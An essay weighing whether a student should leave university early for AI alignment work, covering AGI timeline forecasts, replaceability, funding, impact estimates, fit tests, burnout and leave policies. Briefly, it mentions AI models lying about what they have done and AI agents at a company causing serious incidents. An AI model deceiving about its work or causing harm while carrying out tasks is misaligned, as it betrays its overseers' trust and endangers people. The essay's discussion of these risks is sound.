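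The Metaculus median for general AI also moved later and then most of the way back. It was April 2030 in a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), April 2033 a year later, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and November 2030 by October 2026. The median for weakly general AI has also moved later. The Decoder once reported it as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in 2020. It was December 2026 in an old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and is now September 2027.

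The 50% date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

These changes alone don't show whether current forecasts are too early or too late, but shorter-term predictions offer some help because people can already check them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had expected the least AI progress. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it.

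Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already scored 94% by September 2026. The AI researchers in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an important unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet fully validated the result.

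This is a good reason to discount a median of 2050, especially one from a survey that closed before the summer of 2026, but it is weaker evidence for 2027. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concerned benchmarks and company revenue, and forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires doing nearly all kinds of office work well, including work that nobody can score automatically.

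A reasonable student could assign a 20% chance to a one-year horizon, 30% to four years, 30% to ten and 20% to 24, though these probabilities are also illustrative. Staying would then yield about 0.2 more years of work than leaving, even though the student sees a 50% chance that AI will end their useful work within four years. Doubling the weight of the two shorter horizons would make leaving the better choice. Because the margin is so small, the student's estimates of s and m matter more than another month of reading about timelines.

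### When AI takes over a newcomer's work

The date when AI can do a beginner's work may matter more to this decision than the date of AGI. A beginner in empirical alignment research spends much of their time writing code and running experiments, and AI could take over those tasks years before it can run a research programme. The student's time to contribute would then end sooner than a senior researcher's, unless the student had moved on to harder work by then.

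At Anthropic, AI already does a lot of the work, but people still direct it. METR's interviews suggested that AI mainly assisted researchers there rather than contributing fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

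Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, broadly agreed with the findings. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models from July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

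Research judgement seems harder to automate than programming. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. If that pattern held, a student would lose little by letting agents write the code, and would still be useful for noticing when the results were wrong. But this is only two cases, and companies have released stronger models since.

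Some evidence already weakens the case for assuming that AI will lack research taste for long. The August update from the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which the model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at this skill. The test used tasks with verifiable answers, but research taste matters most when no one can check the answer quickly, so the finding may not carry over to alignment.

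OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A student who starts a two-year program in late 2026 would graduate a few months after that date. OpenAI may miss its target, and it has a commercial reason to sound confident. If it succeeds, a graduate would compete for a first research job with software designed to do the same work.

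This possibility is a weaker reason to leave than it seems. A student who left now for a job running experiments might get about 16 months of work before the target date. The value of those months would depend on how quickly the student took on work that AI still did badly. A student with a good mentor might manage this, but one who spent the time on routine coding would face the same competition without a degree.

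AI assistance also affects the value of later years. The calculations so far have held productivity constant apart from the effect of the degree. Suppose instead that AI tools raised every researcher's output by 40% a year. With a five-year horizon, two years of study left and the usual inputs, leaving and staying would each yield about 11 years' worth of work at today's productivity. Without that growth, leaving would yield 5 years' worth and staying 4.2. Growth narrows the gap because the years spent studying come first, when researchers are least productive.

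That comparison only works if people remain useful for all five years. It also values all output equally, although one person's extra experiment may matter less once everyone can run many more. Growing productivity is therefore a reason to stay at university only while AI helps alignment researchers rather than replacing them.

### If developers slow down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on developers going as fast as technically feasible, so a student who uses them has to account separately for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. That chance became harder to ignore in 2026.

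In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, according to the Associated Press. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so companies' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one will happen.

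Technical problems could also delay AI, even without an agreement. Halstead suggested in August that progress towards an automated coder might become "alignment bottlenecked", meaning that companies could hand only limited work to models they couldn't trust. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

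A pause of a few weeks in AI development would make almost no difference to the choice, and a delay of a year could strengthen the case for leaving. For a student with two years of university left, the gain from leaving doubles from 0.7 years of work to 1.4 if AI ends their useful work in two years rather than one. The gain then shrinks by 0.2 for each further year. An international agreement that held for a decade would give the student time to graduate and use the degree. With the inputs used here, if a student expected AI to end their useful work in 2027, staying would be the better choice only if the delay exceeded eight years.

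## Whether starting early reduces existential risk

Leaving university early might give a student more years of alignment work, but more work doesn't always mean less existential risk. Suppose a student leaves to develop a test that catches AI models lying about what they have done. Leaving reduces the risk only if the student puts in more hours than they would have while enrolled, the test works, a company or government uses it and acts on a bad result, and that action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

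A student who leaves early may spend the extra hours looking for a job instead of doing research. Any test the student does run may fail because the idea behind it was wrong. 80,000 Hours warns that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, and advises researchers to be uncertain about their own plans.

A test that works reduces existential risk only if AI developers adopt it. 80,000 Hours points out that safer AI systems must stay economically competitive with less safe ones, and that the method must keep working as AI improves. Researchers call the extra cost of building AI safely the alignment tax. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* counts alignment as solved only if a technical solution exists and the tax is low enough for everyone to pay it. This condition is demanding because a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe.

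Even a widely used test might not reduce the risk, because the models might have been harmless anyway, or the catastrophe might come from people misusing a model that does exactly what they ask.

In a made-up example, the test has a 20% chance of working, a 30% chance that companies will adopt it if it works, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe if they do. The overall chance of preventing a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.0001, or six in a million. Doubling the chance of adoption would do as much good as doubling the chance that the test works. A student who is better at persuading officials than at running experiments may therefore reduce risk more by working in policy.

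### Replaceability

Someone who takes a job usually keeps someone else out of it, and that other person might have done much the same work. A simple sum allows for this replaceability:

net addition = own output − next candidate's output in the post + what that candidate does instead

Suppose a student would produce 1.0 units of useful work a year in a research job and the next candidate would have produced 0.9. If that candidate finds other safety work worth 0.5, the net addition is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.6. If the candidate gives up on the field, it is only 0.1. If the employer would have left the post empty, the student displaces nobody and the net addition is the full 1.0. (The units and values are illustrative.)

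The 0.5 is hard to estimate because the next candidate may instead take a job that would have gone to a third person. The formula also doesn't subtract what the student would have produced without the job. A student who could produce 0.3 units a year while enrolled adds only 0.3 by taking the job, not 0.6.

Employers sometimes leave posts empty. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), an appeal for applicants from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. The organisation routinely hires fewer people than it had planned. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without one the money usually goes unspent for another year. An organisation appealing for applicants has a strong incentive to stress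 this, and a year's delay does less harm than losing the money altogether. Still, the organisation is reporting its hiring shortfalls from its own records rather than predicting them.

People who run training programmes in the field report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract five at most, even when hundreds apply. A typical research hire is therefore probably easier to replace than a good grantmaker or programme manager. But averages are a poor guide to any one job, and a student with an offer can ask the employer what would happen if they declined.

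### When replaceability affects the timing

Replaceability often doesn't affect whether a student should leave now or graduate first. For example, a student with two years of study left and a five-year working horizon might produce 5 years' worth of work by leaving and 4.2 by finishing. If only 60% of that work is a net addition in either case, the totals fall to 3.0 and 2.52. Leaving is still better by the same ratio, because the same discount applies to both options.

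It matters only if it differs between now and later. Suppose that with a degree the student could fill posts that employers find hard to fill, so that 75% of their work after graduation was a net addition. The 0.6 years' worth of work they did while enrolled would still count at 60%, which gives 0.36. The 3.6 years' worth they did afterwards would count at 75%, which gives 2.7. Finishing first would then yield 3.06 and narrowly win. (These are again made-up inputs.)

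The discount could also be smaller now than later. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) argues that the benefits of early work compound, especially in AI safety. Coefficient Giving started funding the field in 2015, when very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress, and it mostly paid for training and new research centres. Few other people could have done the work of someone who joined then, and later entrants could build on that work. A student who joins in late 2026 arrives more than a decade later, so they can't expect the same advantage just by starting two years sooner.

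### What the field is short of

AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, according to one analyst's count. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022. The count is rough, partly because it leaves out many academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety. It also includes some people who mostly study other things. For example, it includes 25 staff at one Cambridge institute, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of them worked on the risks of advanced AI.

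Organisers of training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. The number of new people is smaller, because some will take more than one fellowship and others may already work in the field, but many people still want to start.

Alignment organisations are much shorter of senior researchers who can supervise others than of junior researchers. Hiring managers, research leads and funders described this shortage when MATS interviewed 23 of them in late 2025. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision suffers, so organisations may be unable to grow even when they have the money. They therefore look for people who need little supervision. The best evidence that a candidate can work this way is that someone the employer trusts has worked with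 them, which counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

MATS described its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it chose the organisations itself. But MATS trains newcomers and was asking for donations, so reporting that employers couldn't find enough newcomers would have been more convenient, which makes its actual finding more credible.

Other evidence points the same way. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an unofficial count, covers 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% of the roles, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count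 excludes the large AI companies and unadvertised jobs, and eight organisations are a small part of the field.

Job prospects are better outside technical research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running leading organisations in the field. Several thought that, except in technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get hired. Employers found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. A second-year student might speak Mandarin or have a European passport, but hardly any could already run an organisation.

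80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* says the field urgently needs diverse expertise, from technical research to policy and operations. A field can have too many applicants overall and still lack people with particular skills. BlueDot found that employers accept a few impressive projects in place of years of professional experience, so an exceptional student might be hired without that experience.

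The kind of researcher employers want may also be changing. In MATS's 2024 interviews, AI companies and small safety organisations mostly wanted "iterators", people who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for "amplifiers", who manage and support other researchers. By late 2025, technical employers still preferred iterators, but most of those interviewed expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. People who enter the field early to run experiments could therefore be preparing for a job that will soon be less useful.

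There is still a decent argument for early entry. Experienced researchers are scarce partly because so few people entered the field five years ago. Suppose a student needs four years of research before they can mentor others. If they left university in late 2026, they could start mentoring in late 2030, while spending two more years on a degree first could delay that until late 2032. With a five-year horizon, they would get a year of mentoring only if they left. But someone would have to supervise them for much of those four years, so the argument works best for students who already have a mentor. It also assumes that research done while enrolled doesn't count towards the four years.

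Money for AI safety has become more plentiful. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving's total rises from $400 million to $1 billion, and that of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, goes from nothing to $250 million. The whole table adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses and some money appears twice, but the increase is too large to be only a counting error.

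Little of this funding is available to a student who wants to study alone. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $3 million in 2025 and is now in a transitional period that may delay payments. BlueDot expects to give about $4 million in 2026 to people and projects, including new ones. A newcomer could easily be unable to pay rent even if the field as a whole has more money than it can spend well.

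Some people dispute that grantmakers are the obstacle. Someone who has helped another fund choose grants replied to Coefficient Giving's appeal by naming five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million, and asked why the money wasn't reaching them. The grantmaker who wrote the appeal answered that staff often lacked time to investigate requests, that some groups wanted a wider range of donors, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The team was also spending more time finding founders for new projects, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

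The grantmaker said that generalist posts often suit people straight out of undergraduate study, and named four colleagues hired early in their careers. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. This doesn't show that a student should leave before graduating, because "straight out of undergrad" normally means with a degree. The grantmaker also said that the team could take only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers, a problem research organisations share.

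Computing power receives little attention in these hiring surveys. MATS's interviewees suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, mainly so they could practise the kind of engineering that companies do. A student who wants to run large experiments should ask about access to computing power, but there is much stronger evidence that the field is short of supervision than that it is short of computing power.

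### Estimates of one person's effect

Several people have tried to estimate how much one extra person reduces existential risk. The simplest approach is to guess how much the whole field could reduce the risk and work out one person's part in it. One published model assumes that a field of 100,000 people would reduce existential risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumes diminishing returns, with the benefit growing as the logarithm of the number of people. If A is the total reduction, N the ideal size of the field and n its current size, the next person reduces risk by about

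A / (n × ln N)

With 350 people in the field, that is 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or roughly 50 in a million. The field has grown to 1,100 people since the model appeared, which cuts the result by two-thirds, to 16 in a million.

A second version of the model assumes that the existing 350 people reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of the benefit. Each person then reduces the risk by 286 in a million on average, but the median person reduces it by only 31 in a million. A few people at the very top pull the average above even the figure for someone at the 90th percentile. The model also assumes that existential risk from AI is above 20%. Its author called the model extremely naive and simple.

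*The impact you might have working on AI safety* estimates a researcher's impact by how much sooner their work would solve alignment, instead of by the number of researchers. It assumes that alignment is either solved or unsolved when the first AGI arrives, and that an unsafe AGI would wipe out humanity. A researcher then prevents a catastrophe only if their work brings the solution forward and AGI arrives between the new date and the original one. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in the year when researchers would otherwise have found the solution. Bringing the solution forward by one day would avert a catastrophe with a chance of about 0.1 / 365, or 274 in a million, if that AGI was otherwise sure to be unsafe. Nobody knows whether one more newcomer could speed up the whole field by a day.

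In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), Jordan Taylor tried many combinations of beliefs about AI and the future and found that safety work looked extremely valuable unless someone held a fairly specific set of confident beliefs. But a commenter pointed out that Taylor had divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. That gives the average person's effect, while a student needs to know what one more person would add. If 500 people would have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 would, the second 500 add less than the first. The commenter suggested assuming instead that every doubling of the field's total effort cuts the risk by the same amount.

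Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard might expect that a hundred times as many ordinary researchers would achieve almost nothing, but that the right small group could solve it. On this view, a newcomer's value would depend almost entirely on their chance of belonging to such a group.

A more sceptical calculation from 2026, based on deliberately modest assumptions, valued a year of one safety researcher's work at about $5 million in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, those donations would save 1,000 lives. If an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, reducing its probability by about one in eight million would save the same number in expectation.

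The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", so it can compare a student group with a research stipend without guessing how much either reduces existential risk. A student could use the same measure to choose between two research jobs, but it wouldn't help them decide whether the research is worth doing at all.

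Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take calculations of this kind literally when many of the inputs are guesses. He thought people should adjust the results well down towards what is normal for similar projects, and that most who tried this adjusted far too little. He was writing about charity, where people can often check later whether a programme worked. His warning applies even more strongly to existential risk, because no one can observe the catastrophes that a researcher prevented.

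### From the average researcher to one early entrant

The next table works through an example with 3,000 people in the field, and all its inputs are illustrative. In the middle column, the field reduces existential risk by 2 percentage points, an average of 6.7 in a million per person. If every doubling of the field from one person onward reduced risk by the same amount, the next newcomer would contribute about 1/ln(3,000), or an eighth, of that average. Allowing for replaceability lowers the newcomer's contribution to 0.5 in a million.

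This is the effect of a whole five-year career, most of which would still happen if the student finished their degree. If leaving early yields 5 years' worth of work and staying yields 4.2, leaving early accounts for 0.8 / 5, or 16%, of the total.

| Reduction in existential risk | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, in percentage points | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Average person, per million | 0.33 | 6.7 | 33 |
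| Next person's effect as a share of the average | 1/20 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Share left after replaceability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Next person's career, per million | 0.003 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Part gained by leaving early, per million | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 2.7 |

The high answer is 5,000 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 100. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the expected number of lives saved by leaving early is about four in the low column, 640 in the middle and 21,000 in the high one. A student could reasonably defend any of these answers, so the calculation can't show that leaving is worth it. But it shows why someone who accepts the middle column might take the choice very seriously, even though their chance of personally preventing a catastrophe is tiny.

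Some people think that chance is too small to act on. Philosophers call an argument a "Pascal's mugging" when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify almost any sacrifice. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), one participant answered that a person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't that small. Another asked what the chance actually is, and how high it would have to be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seatbelt. The same question applies to students. A leave of absence for a paid fellowship is a fairly small sacrifice, but a foreign student who gives up a degree and a visa sacrifices much more for the same small chance.

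How good someone is at the work may matter more than when they start. 80,000 Hours thinks choosing a path that suits someone probably raises their impact by more than a delay lowers it. It was discussing doctorates, but the same reasoning applies here. With the made-up inputs above, leaving early adds 0.8 years of work to 4.2, an increase of 19%. A student would do better to stay if their last two years of university helped them find work in which they were twice as productive. They would not need to wait if they already had such work and a supervisor who could confirm it.

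### How an early start can do nothing, or harm

The most familiar worry is that alignment work also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible, is an example. The problem is hard to avoid because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products. A student who helps develop such a method may increase existential risk if it also brings dangerous AI closer. Tests for deception seem less likely to do this than methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably, though a company could use the results of either to improve a product.

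A newcomer also takes up a mentor's time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a senior researcher produces 4 units of work a year and spends a tenth of their time on a new recruit. The mentor then produces 0.4 fewer units. If the recruit produces only 0.3 units in the first year, the team ends the year 0.1 units worse off. That may be worthwhile if the recruit stays for five years and improves, but not if the working horizon is only a year or the recruit soon leaves. A student who learned the basics before joining would need less of the mentor's time.

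Weak research can be worse than none if people trust it. A badly designed test might convince a company that a dangerous model is safe. MATS's interviewees also complained that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, and more experienced colleagues then have to rewrite it. Many weak papers disappear without doing damage, and one person involved in training newcomers thinks research rarely does harm except by spreading dangerous information or wasting a mentor's time. That seems right for a first project that someone checks, but less so for a result that a company might use to justify releasing a model.

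Grantmaking and operations can do damage more quickly. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's appeal thought the organisation's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Whether or not that is fair, a grant intended to make AI safer can help a company that speeds up AI development. A dropout who quickly gained control of large grants could make the same mistake with much less experience.

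Rushing makes several of these harms more likely. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, thinks it is bad to hurry into a job that is a mediocre fit. If necessary, he would rather people stayed out of AI-related jobs while they built skills and waited for a great fit. He also warns against treating the present as a time to be a hero, and prefers people to work hard at a sustainable pace. A student who thinks only two years are left will find the advice to wait hard to accept, but the advice about poor fit still applies.

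### The dispute over working at AI companies

People who favour working inside AI companies argue that it is the most direct way to get useful results adopted. MATS found that companies separate safety research from the work of applying it to products. The product work has to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS concluded that no one can study this outside the companies. An outsider could therefore develop a good method without learning why a company couldn't use it.

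Karnofsky adds that one careful company could do a lot of good if it were among the leaders. It could use powerful AI for alignment research, test its own models for signs of danger and warn the world if it found any. It could also make deals with competitors and use its credibility to lobby for safety standards. A company far behind would find most of this difficult, so on this view it makes sense for people who worry about AI to help a careful company stay near the front.

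The main objection to doing safety work at an AI company is that it gives the company credibility whether or not the company deserves it. Its leaders can point to a respected safety team when they recruit engineers, reassure politicians or raise money, and then overrule the team when a release is at stake. Karnofsky accepts that companies can do harm and that being careful and being successful are "arguably contradictory" aims. The conflict became easier to see in 2026, when Anthropic was speeding up its own development while its chief executive called for a slowdown. OpenAI's pause in training that year suggests that safety concerns can outweigh speed, though the company paused only after its agents had caused serious incidents.

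Defenders of working there sometimes reply that if worried people refuse these jobs, less worried people will take them. But replaceability limits the good a person can do as well as the harm. If the company could easily hire someone equally careful, a student's refusal would do little harm. A student who would be hard to replace might add a lot of safety work, but might also give the company a lot of credibility. The reply is strongest for someone who would be noticeably more careful than the next candidate and have some say over what the company does.

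A student who has just left university will rarely have much say in what an AI company releases. MATS found that companies mostly fill product jobs from their existing engineers, because the work takes skills that usually take years in industry to develop. That leaves research jobs, which are further from decisions about releases. 80,000 Hours still thinks the best way to learn empirical research is to work somewhere with excellent engineering and research, and says the top three places are probably Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warns that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm.

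The strength of either case depends heavily on the job. Before accepting one, a student could ask whether the team's results have ever delayed or changed a release, whether the team can publish results that embarrass the company, and how much of its work also improves products. A student who learned research skills for two years and then left might do less harm than one who stayed for the salary, but only if the work wasn't speeding up dangerous AI. Joining an independent safety organisation would avoid much of this dispute, but the student would be further from the people who build the models.

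### If extinction is very unlikely

Gary Marcus thinks human extinction is very unlikely but considers working on AI safety noble. These views are compatible because AI can cause serious harm without killing everyone. The essay *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* also supports safety work, though it puts the chance that AI will doom humanity in the next 15 years at 2.76%.

A 2.76% chance is about one in 36, which is far below Christiano's 50% but still very high for a catastrophe of that size. If alignment research removed a tenth of the risk in either case, it would do about 18 times as much good if the risk were 50%. The difference could be smaller if a lower risk meant an easier problem, because each researcher might then remove a larger share of the risk. If the risk were low enough, other problems would deserve more attention. One person's quick guess is that working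 on AI safety becomes no better than earning money to donate to GiveWell's top charities when the chance of doom is around one in 10,000.

For the decision about university, Marcus's view of timing matters more than his view of extinction. Someone who shares his doubts about AGI arriving soon should plan on having many years to work, probably more than the nine-year break-even point in the earlier example. That student could still choose a career in alignment and start research before graduating, but would have little reason to give up the degree unless an unusually good job was available now and wouldn't be later.

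## Testing fit and leaving in reversible steps

A student who needs an unusually good job to justify leaving can look for one while still enrolled, and find out along the way whether they are good at the work and like it. The least demanding tests take a few hours a week, so it makes sense to start with those and stop early if they go badly.

### From a first course to a job offer

A structured course takes about four to eight weeks. Finishing one is weak evidence for leaving, because most motivated students can get through exercises with known answers. Dreading every session is much stronger evidence against leaving. In *deco's quick takes*, deco described two months that included the ARENA and ARBOx bootcamps. Claude's edit of the post summarized them as a move from impostor syndrome to clarity, but this is one positive anecdote in a chatbot's words. A teaching assistant who has watched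 the student get stuck is a better judge of fit.

The next step up is a small piece of research that a stranger can check, such as rerunning one experiment from a published paper. This takes 50 to 100 hours, or five to ten weeks at ten hours a week. The student can send the write-up to the researchers who ran the original experiment, who know which steps are difficult. Results that don't match the paper aren't necessarily a failure, because the paper may be wrong. But if the student can't suggest why the results differ, or can't explain their own code without an AI agent, that counts against leaving.

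A supervised project usually takes a term or longer, and the supervisor sees how the student works as well as what they produce. Praise is easy to give, so the student should ask whether the supervisor would take them on for another three months and pay them for it. A yes is good evidence for leaving. Warm praise without an offer of more work is closer to a no, unless the supervisor has no money to fund it.

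A summer placement of ten to twelve weeks provides 400 hours or more of full-time work without missing a lecture. It shows whether the student can do research all day, including in the weeks when nothing works. An offer to stay on is the best evidence of fit, because the employer loses money if it hires the wrong person. Enjoying the summer is weaker evidence. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, some students at startup programmes in San Francisco said they were learning more in a month than in a semester of lectures. They may be right, but they were living with other founders and had not yet been through a long period of setbacks.

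Applications to fellowships and jobs come last only because accepting an offer is a large commitment. Each application takes a few evenings, so a student can start in the first term. The assessors are strangers who can compare the student with many other candidates, which makes their decisions useful evidence. A written offer with a salary and a start date is a reason to leave, or at least to take a leave of absence. Reaching a final round is a reason to apply again while enrolled. A year of applications without an interview is a strong reason not to leave now, even though the best-known programmes reject most applicants.

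Suppose a student has a 20% chance of finding a research job within a year of leaving. The table uses made-up pass rates to show how each result changes that chance. For the project and the placement, a "pass" means an offer of more work.

| Test | Pass rate among students who would get a job | Pass rate among the rest | Chance of a job after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
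| Supervised project | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Summer placement | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

Of all students, 12% (20% × 60%) would pass the project and get a job, and another 12% (80% × 15%) would pass and not get one, so passing raises the chance of a job from 20% to 50%. Passing the course hardly raises the chance, but failing it nearly rules the plan out. Small tests are mostly useful for stopping early. Results from different rows can't be combined as if they were independent, because one mentor's good opinion may lead to the project, the placement and the job.

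These tests measure whether someone will hire the student soon, not how good a researcher the student could become, which takes much longer to find out. One commenter on a 2022 post about newcomers to alignment had heard from researchers that less than six months of work is hard to evaluate, and that one to two years is more realistic. The commenter also reported a claim by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has trained others, that people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through first. If that is right, neither a test that fits into a degree nor a one-year leave can show how talented the student is.

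One person's assessment can also be badly wrong. Another commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when, in 2015, a senior person told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment. The commenter stayed in the field, and two years later the senior person took it back. The commenter added that they hadn't yet done much impressive research, so even the correction might have been premature.

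It also helps to have people outside the field judge the student's work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers may be creating new problems by freeing themselves from the baggage of academic machine learning. A lecturer in machine learning or statistics can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion without caring whether the student leaves, though someone in alignment is better placed to judge whether the conclusion matters.

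### Resilience, burnout and pressure

Blair told Forbes that she would recommend leaving only to extremely resilient people. Few students know whether they are that resilient, but they can look at how they have behaved so far. A student who has kept a project going for two months without deadlines, and who sent the next application soon after a rejection, has some evidence of resilience. A student who has only ever worked to someone else's timetable could try working without one for a summer.

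Someone about to leave Stanford to work on alignment wrote the post that drew those replies, *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. The writer had heard that the Bay Area rationalists, whose community overlaps with AI safety, had a burnout problem, but didn't know whether it was worse than elsewhere. The writer suspected that people burn out partly because the community treats ability as fixed and keeps hinting that they don't have enough of it. The post argues that most people can improve far more than this attitude implies.

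One former researcher, however, replied that they wished they had given up sooner and thought they would have been better off if the field had told them to. They were glad to now have a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning. Others thought it was better for many people to try and fail than for the field to turn them away. Both views are compatible with trying for a limited time.

Another reply describes how pressure builds in someone who believes that the world will end unless they help. They can't justify a day off, and if they also believe that they aren't good enough to help, more work brings no relief. One commenter worried less about people who stay excited for years than about those who push themselves into research out of a vague sense of obligation. It is useful to check for this before leaving university. A student who dreads the research but feels guilty at the thought of stopping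 should probably not make it their full-time job.

One reader urged the author to talk to relatives and student support services, since wanting a drastic change can be a symptom of depression, exhaustion with the degree or relationship problems. The author answered that they had made the decision offline long before. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of AI safety, collapsed at about the same time, and someone warned in a reply that money for alignment would be much tighter for at least a few months.

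All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who chose to reply. Nobody seems to have published a survey of burnout among people who enter alignment, let alone among those who left university to do it. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that the field is either unusually harmful or safe.

Students also face social pressure to stay. edwardf8, who travelled from Carnegie Mellon to a workshop in Boston in March 2026, wrote down the advice that the world won't end in five years, so students should stay and build solid foundations, and expected a lot of discussion about this view. Depending on the gathering, a student may hear that leaving is brave or foolish from people who haven't seen their work.

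Isolation is easier to foresee. Wadham College, Oxford's *Undergraduate Suspension of Status* says that students who pause their studies will inevitably lose some of their support networks, and that staying on in Oxford without being a student can be particularly hard. A student who moves to Berkeley may instead have colleagues, flatmates and friends who all work in the same field, and losing a job there could mean losing all three. It would be wise to keep in touch with a few people who aren't interested in AI.

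### The right to come back

Taking time off is fairly common. The Harvard Crimson (2018) reported that roughly one in 20 Harvard undergraduates takes a leave each year, including leaves the college imposes. At a college of about 7,000, that is about 350 people a year, far more than the ten or so students Jurković counted in Boston over three years.

Universities differ in what students can count on after leaving. The next table compares the rules in Stanford's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Undergraduate Students*, MIT's *Requesting a Leave of Absence (LOA)*, Georgia Tech's *VIII. Withdrawal/Readmission* and Wadham's policy.

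| University | Time away | Way back | Main catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | One year, extendable to two in total | As a continuing student, if in good standing | The student must request the extension before the first year ends |
| MIT | One leave, of one to four semesters | Application to return | The student must request the leave within ten days of the first day of classes |
| Georgia Tech | Up to two terms in a row, counting summer | Re-enrolment without an application | After three missed terms the student must apply, with no guarantee |
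| Wadham College, Oxford | Normally exactly one year | Often an exam or essays first | The college doesn't consider requests for a gap year |

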